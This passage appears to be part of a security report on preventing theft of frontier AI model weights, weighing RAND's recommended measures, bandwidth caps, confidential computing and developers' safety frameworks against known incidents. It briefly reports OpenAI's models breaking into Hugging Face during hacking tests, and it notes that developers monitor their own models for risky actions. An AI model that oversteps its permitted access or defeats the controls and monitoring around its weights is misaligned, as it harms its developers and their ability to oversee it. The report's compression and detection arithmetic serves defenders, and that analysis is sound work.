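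Ranking by capability can protect the first victim of a method, and the Metasploit result suggests that capability sometimes predicts use quite well. But it is a poor way to put defences in order. The most capable states could attempt nearly every method on RAND's list, so a company that fears them would have too many items at the top, as with CVSS. Those states' capabilities are also the hardest to judge, and RAND's experts disagreed most about them.

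If states secretly use stolen credentials, software flaws and insiders, as other attackers do, their hidden attacks raise all the estimates but leave the order much the same. In the worked example, doubling the estimates for all four paths brings the total to 28 per cent, and halving break-ins still lowers it much more than removing the physical path does. If states mostly use methods missing from the public record, the order could be badly wrong.

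The public evidence favours the first possibility, though not decisively. State hackers have relied on known flaws, stolen keys and tampered updates, and they have little reason to risk rarer tools while ordinary ones work. That argument weakens as the company blocks the ordinary methods, because hackers then have more reason to use the rarer tools.

Most owners would therefore do best to rank defences by evidence first and give capability more weight later. The evidence should decide the order in which they buy defences while common methods would still work against them. Once staged attacks using those methods regularly fail, the record is of little further use for predicting what a determined state would try next, and feasibility scores become the better guide.

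### Attackers who change paths

The example also assumes that an intruder who meets a better defence gives up. Some will, especially criminals who can find an easier victim. Someone who wants one particular model may try another path.

Suppose the company halves break-ins, but a quarter of the thefts this would have prevented happen through an insider instead. The insider path rises from 4 to 5 per cent, and the total falls by 2.8 points to 12.0 per cent. Without the shift to insiders, the total would have fallen by 3.7 points to 11.1 per cent.

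In the extreme case, an attacker knows all four paths and uses only the best one. The company's total risk is then the 8 per cent risk from break-ins. Halving that risk halves the total, while improving defences on any other path first achieves nothing. Break-ins and insiders then each pose a 4 per cent risk, so the company has to reduce both to make further progress. Against this kind of attacker, it is more important to start with the weakest path and less useful to perfect any single one.

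RAND adds that states can often switch to another attack path at little cost. They build attack tools in advance and reuse them many times, so trying one more path costs them less than developing a new attack. Defences near the end of the route, such as the cap on outgoing data, are harder to avoid because several paths lead through them.

### Defences that take years

Some defences can't start working this year, however much the company spends. An isolated data centre needs a site, a design and specialised hardware, and RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years. If the company ranked defences by their benefit over the next year, these would all come last every year, and it would never start building them.

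The comparison should cover the period in which the company expects to need protection. For example, two defences might have the same total cost, but one cuts 2 points a year from the start, while the other cuts 4 points a year but takes three years to build. Over five years, the quick one removes 10 points in total and the slow one 8. Over ten years, the quick one removes 20 and the slow one 28.

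RAND advises organisations that need to climb several security levels quickly to begin the slow measures alongside the basic ones. A cheaper approach is to pay early only for the parts that cause the delay, such as design work and hardware orders, and decide on the rest when there is more evidence. This lets an organisation finish the slow measures sooner if it needs them, without taking much from the patching budget.

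### Losses that can't be undone

An owner can't take back stolen weights, so each year's risk adds to the chance of a permanent loss. At 14.8 per cent a year, the company in the example has a 55 per cent chance of losing its weights at least once in five years. Buying the cap immediately lowers that chance to 33 per cent, but waiting two years to buy it lowers the chance only to 43 per cent. When two defences are almost equal in value, the one that works sooner should therefore usually come first.

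The harm also depends on the thief. A criminal who threatens to publish an ageing model may do limited damage, while a state that quietly runs a frontier model for military purposes could do far more. If the company judges a theft through the physical path to be ten times as harmful as one through a break-in, removing that path is worth the equivalent of 4.3 points and ranks above halving break-ins. Raising the path's chance to 5 per cent has the same effect on the order.

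Such factors are legitimate, but the company could easily use them to justify a favourite project, because nobody can measure the harm of a theft that hasn't happened. The company should set them before it calculates the ranking, and use the same factor for every path that the same kind of thief might take. States also break in over networks and recruit insiders, so a factor of ten for thefts by states raises the value of patching and access limits as well as guards.

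## Common security recommendations tested against the record

In 2024 RAND singled out eight measures as urgent for companies that develop frontier models. It relied mainly on interviews and workshops with experts, so the known thefts and leaks are a fairly independent test of its advice. Many of the assessments here are judgement calls, because victims seldom publish enough detail to show whether a measure would have prevented the theft or leak.

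### A plan and fewer copies

RAND recommends that each developer have a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights. Writing one makes a company work out where its weights are and who could take them, though the plan itself doesn't keep anyone out. Fireworks might have benefited, because a thorough plan would have covered both the evaluation settings that held customers' keys and the outside cloud provider.

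RAND says planning for the aftermath of a theft is important but leaves it outside its study. Meta's takedown requests barely slowed the spread of LLaMA, so developers can't count on getting a stolen model back, but they can decide in advance whom to tell. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, a much broader definition than California's.

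RAND also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. Stricter control of copies would probably have reduced the damage in three known incidents. NovelAI's intruder found the image model and the source code in the same break-in. Backups were the weak point at the CIA, and Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure included backups.

RAND's SL2 includes monitoring of weight copies "across the organization network". This would not have helped against the leaks of LLaMA, Stable Diffusion or Miqu, because their owners had deliberately sent copies outside their networks, and the leaks happened there.

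### Fewer people and narrower access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

The record can't settle the disagreement over how many people should have access to weights, because nobody has confirmed that an employee of a frontier developer took its weights. It does suggest that the kind of access matters as much as the number of people who have it. Only a few customers had Miqu, but it still leaked because an employee of one of them could copy the file. RAND argues that a better interface would ease the disagreement, since many people can safely work with a model if none of them can copy it.

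Another of the eight measures is hardened interfaces, which at SL3 means authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that allows a few simple operations and contains as little outside code as possible. Two exposed keys show the benefit of restricting operations. The xAI key only let strangers query unreleased models, while the Hugging Face token that Wiz found would probably have let them download private ones.

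A restricted interface might also have kept the first Fireworks intruder away from customers' incomplete models. It helps much less when the intruder controls the underlying machine, as at Hugging Face and on the Ray clusters, and it doesn't stop distillation.

### Insiders, layers and staged attacks

An insider programme includes staff training, a way to report suspicions, and monitoring for unusual use of sensitive files. xAI says such monitoring exposed its engineer's copying within weeks. At Google, a colleague was scanning Ding's badge while he was in China, so training staff to report odd requests might have exposed him sooner. These programmes cover only a company's own staff, so they would not have covered the person who leaked Miqu, who worked for a customer.

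Screening has limits too. KnowBe4's North Korean recruit passed every check before security software triggered an alert. This illustrates layered defence, in which one control catches what another misses. RAND requires two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The benefit of layered defences depends on the layers being independent. If each stops nine intruders in ten, two independent layers let through one in a hundred. If the same stolen credential opens both, they let through one in ten, the same as a single layer. Attackers used stolen tokens to bypass several of LiteLLM's release controls in October 2026, and Bybit's approvers all trusted the same altered page. More layers of the same kind would not have helped either company.

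RAND recommends testing defences by hiring skilled outsiders to imitate real attackers. At SL3, these testers get substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test insider attacks. At SL4, they also try to get the weights out of the system. Even a modest test would probably have found the open control panels on the Ray clusters, and perhaps Microsoft's overly broad link. It would have been much less likely to find the SolarWinds backdoor.

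Tests can also cause incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking ability. Testers therefore have to contain the attacker as well as watch the defences, particularly if the attacker is an AI agent.

### Confidential computing

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the hardware, so an administrator or intruder who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. The owner releases the key only after the hardware proves that it is running approved software.

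This could have helped in the second Fireworks breach, if the files included weights, because the intruder ran an unapproved program on the research machines. It could also have prevented the Miqu leak by letting Mistral's customer run the model without any of its employees having a readable copy. But in mid-2024, several months after that leak, RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production.

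Confidential computing doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw or contains a malicious package, because the attacker is then inside the protected area. It also doesn't stop someone who has permission to export the weights. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that it is vulnerable to physical access too. They extracted keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD servers by connecting equipment that cost under $1,000 to the memory. An owner who rents machines therefore still has to trust the provider's staff, though less than without confidential computing.

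### Limits on outgoing data

RAND's SL4 includes hardware-enforced caps on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, but a cap isn't one of the eight urgent measures. No known theft of weights has involved such a cap, so the argument for it rests more on arithmetic than on incidents.

A two-terabyte file takes 44 hours to send out at 100 megabits a second and 185 days at 1 megabit a second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found in January 2026 that compression could cut the time 16-fold or more. A 16-fold cut would reduce the 185 days to about 12.

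The delay is useful only if somebody is looking for the transfer. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing it each day, the chance that a transfer lasting T days goes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. The table uses an invented p of 5 per cent:

| Cap | Time to move two terabytes | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 91% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | Under 0.01% |
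| 1 megabit a second, with compression | 12 days | 54% |

Compressing the weights raises a thief's chance of success from very low to about half. A company that relies on capping data transfers therefore also has to get better at noticing them. If it has a 25 per cent chance of noticing each day, the chance of success with compression falls to 3 per cent.

RAND reports that experts debated such limits heatedly. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely disrupt legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and could not be introduced without severely harming legitimate use.

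Both sides may be right about different systems. At one megabit a second, a machine can send about 125,000 characters of plain text every second, enough to answer roughly 300 people at 100 tokens a second each. A machine that serves only text can therefore work under a very tight cap, but one that generates video can't, and researchers who regularly move checkpoints between sites need far more capacity still.

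The recorded thefts give some indirect support for capping outbound network traffic. The thieves who said they took 780 gigabytes from Electronic Arts evidently met no effective limit. But a cap wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, as Schulte may have done at the CIA, and it is irrelevant to a customer who already has the file.

### What developers now promise

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such commitments are voluntary. The companies differ in which attackers they promise to stop.

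Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the company's ASL-3 protections. In 2025 Anthropic said these protect weights against "non-state threat actors". The protections include limits on outgoing bandwidth, control over the software on staff computers, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said the biological and chemical dangers that prompted the standard involve many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and said that relatively few employees could steal the weights.

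The LLaMA leak is a reason to doubt that argument, because one person's upload was enough to make the models available to everyone. Anthropic may be right that a trick is more likely, but an insider who published the weights would create the same danger, and the company could not fix it with an update.

Anthropic also describes a higher standard, roughly equal to RAND's SL4, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, a company would also have to guard against malicious employees, including its chief executive. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy commits it to delays only in some situations,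 such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" capability level, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. These triggers determine when protection must improve, but not which attackers it must stop.

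That gap became pressing in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its rules were outdated and began rewriting them. The company also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of one type of training. OpenAI says it monitors the Astra model for risky actions, even during training. These steps are mainly meant to contain the company's own models, though tighter network access should also hinder thieves.

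Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers directly to RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires each company to set a security goal that names the attackers it is defending against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code is therefore broader on insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, but it gives companies more room to decide how far to defend against states. OpenAI has a separate document for models covered by the EU's AI Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses legal thresholds for computing power that OpenAI's own framework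 doesn't depend on.

### Where the commitments fit the record

The commitments match the record best on ordinary break-ins. Anthropic (2026) lists controls that it planned in 2024 for ASL-3. Staff would need a hardware key and a colleague's approval to access weights, and their access would be temporary. The company would also patch computers automatically, scan outside software and check its cloud systems for mistakes. Each control addresses a method that attackers have used against many victims.

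The same list includes fake weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake file, so an alarm on it could expose an intruder or an employee whose other activity looks normal. As far as is publicly known, the CIA had no comparable alarm to warn it about Schulte.

Anthropic has also put basic improvements ahead of more ambitious research. Anthropic (2026) argues in its current security goals that security depends on the weakest link, and therefore on getting many small things right. It aims to complete most of a long list of improvements by July 2027, and in May 2026 it postponed part of a project on isolated networks to speed them up. It also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Such records might have exposed the copying at Google and the CIA sooner.

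#### Copies that other organisations hold

Copies held by customers and suppliers get much less attention, although people with permitted access are behind most of the confirmed losses of weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only to Microsoft. OpenAI has since arranged to use computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, so its weights may now be in more places.

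Anthropic's list of controls covers suppliers' software and hardware in some detail, but includes little about weights on other companies' machines. The EU code calls for signatories to keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. The register would help most if companies also listed copies at cloud providers and early customers. RAND's SL3 goes further: suppliers should be about as secure as the developer. Fireworks' cloud provider apparently didn't meet that standard.

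#### Spending on methods with little public evidence

Developers also spend money on threats that have rarely or never led to a known loss of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes research into extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic justifies this research by saying that it may one day be among the "targets of the world’s best-resourced attackers". That argument rests on what attackers could do, which is reasonable for a defence that takes years to build. Isolation would also block many ordinary break-ins, so the main doubt is whether a developer needs such a drastic measure.

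In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put much effort into the corresponding physical security.

Anthropic's other project checks that answers really come from a particular set of weights, which protects against someone secretly altering a model but not against theft. The swap at Prime Intellect in November has since strengthened the evidence for that threat. Anthropic also considered continuously vetting staff in high-risk jobs and running a trial in which even researchers would use models only through an interface. It chose neither as one of its first two projects, though the record of stolen credentials and insider theft supports both.

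Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 include sweeps of its premises for hidden listening devices. The best-documented bugs are decades old, and they are of little use for stealing weights. In October 2026 the company added the physical security of data centres to its goals, because it is building more of its own. There is little public evidence of data-centre robberies, but a company that moves out of a cloud provider's building has to replace the provider's guards.
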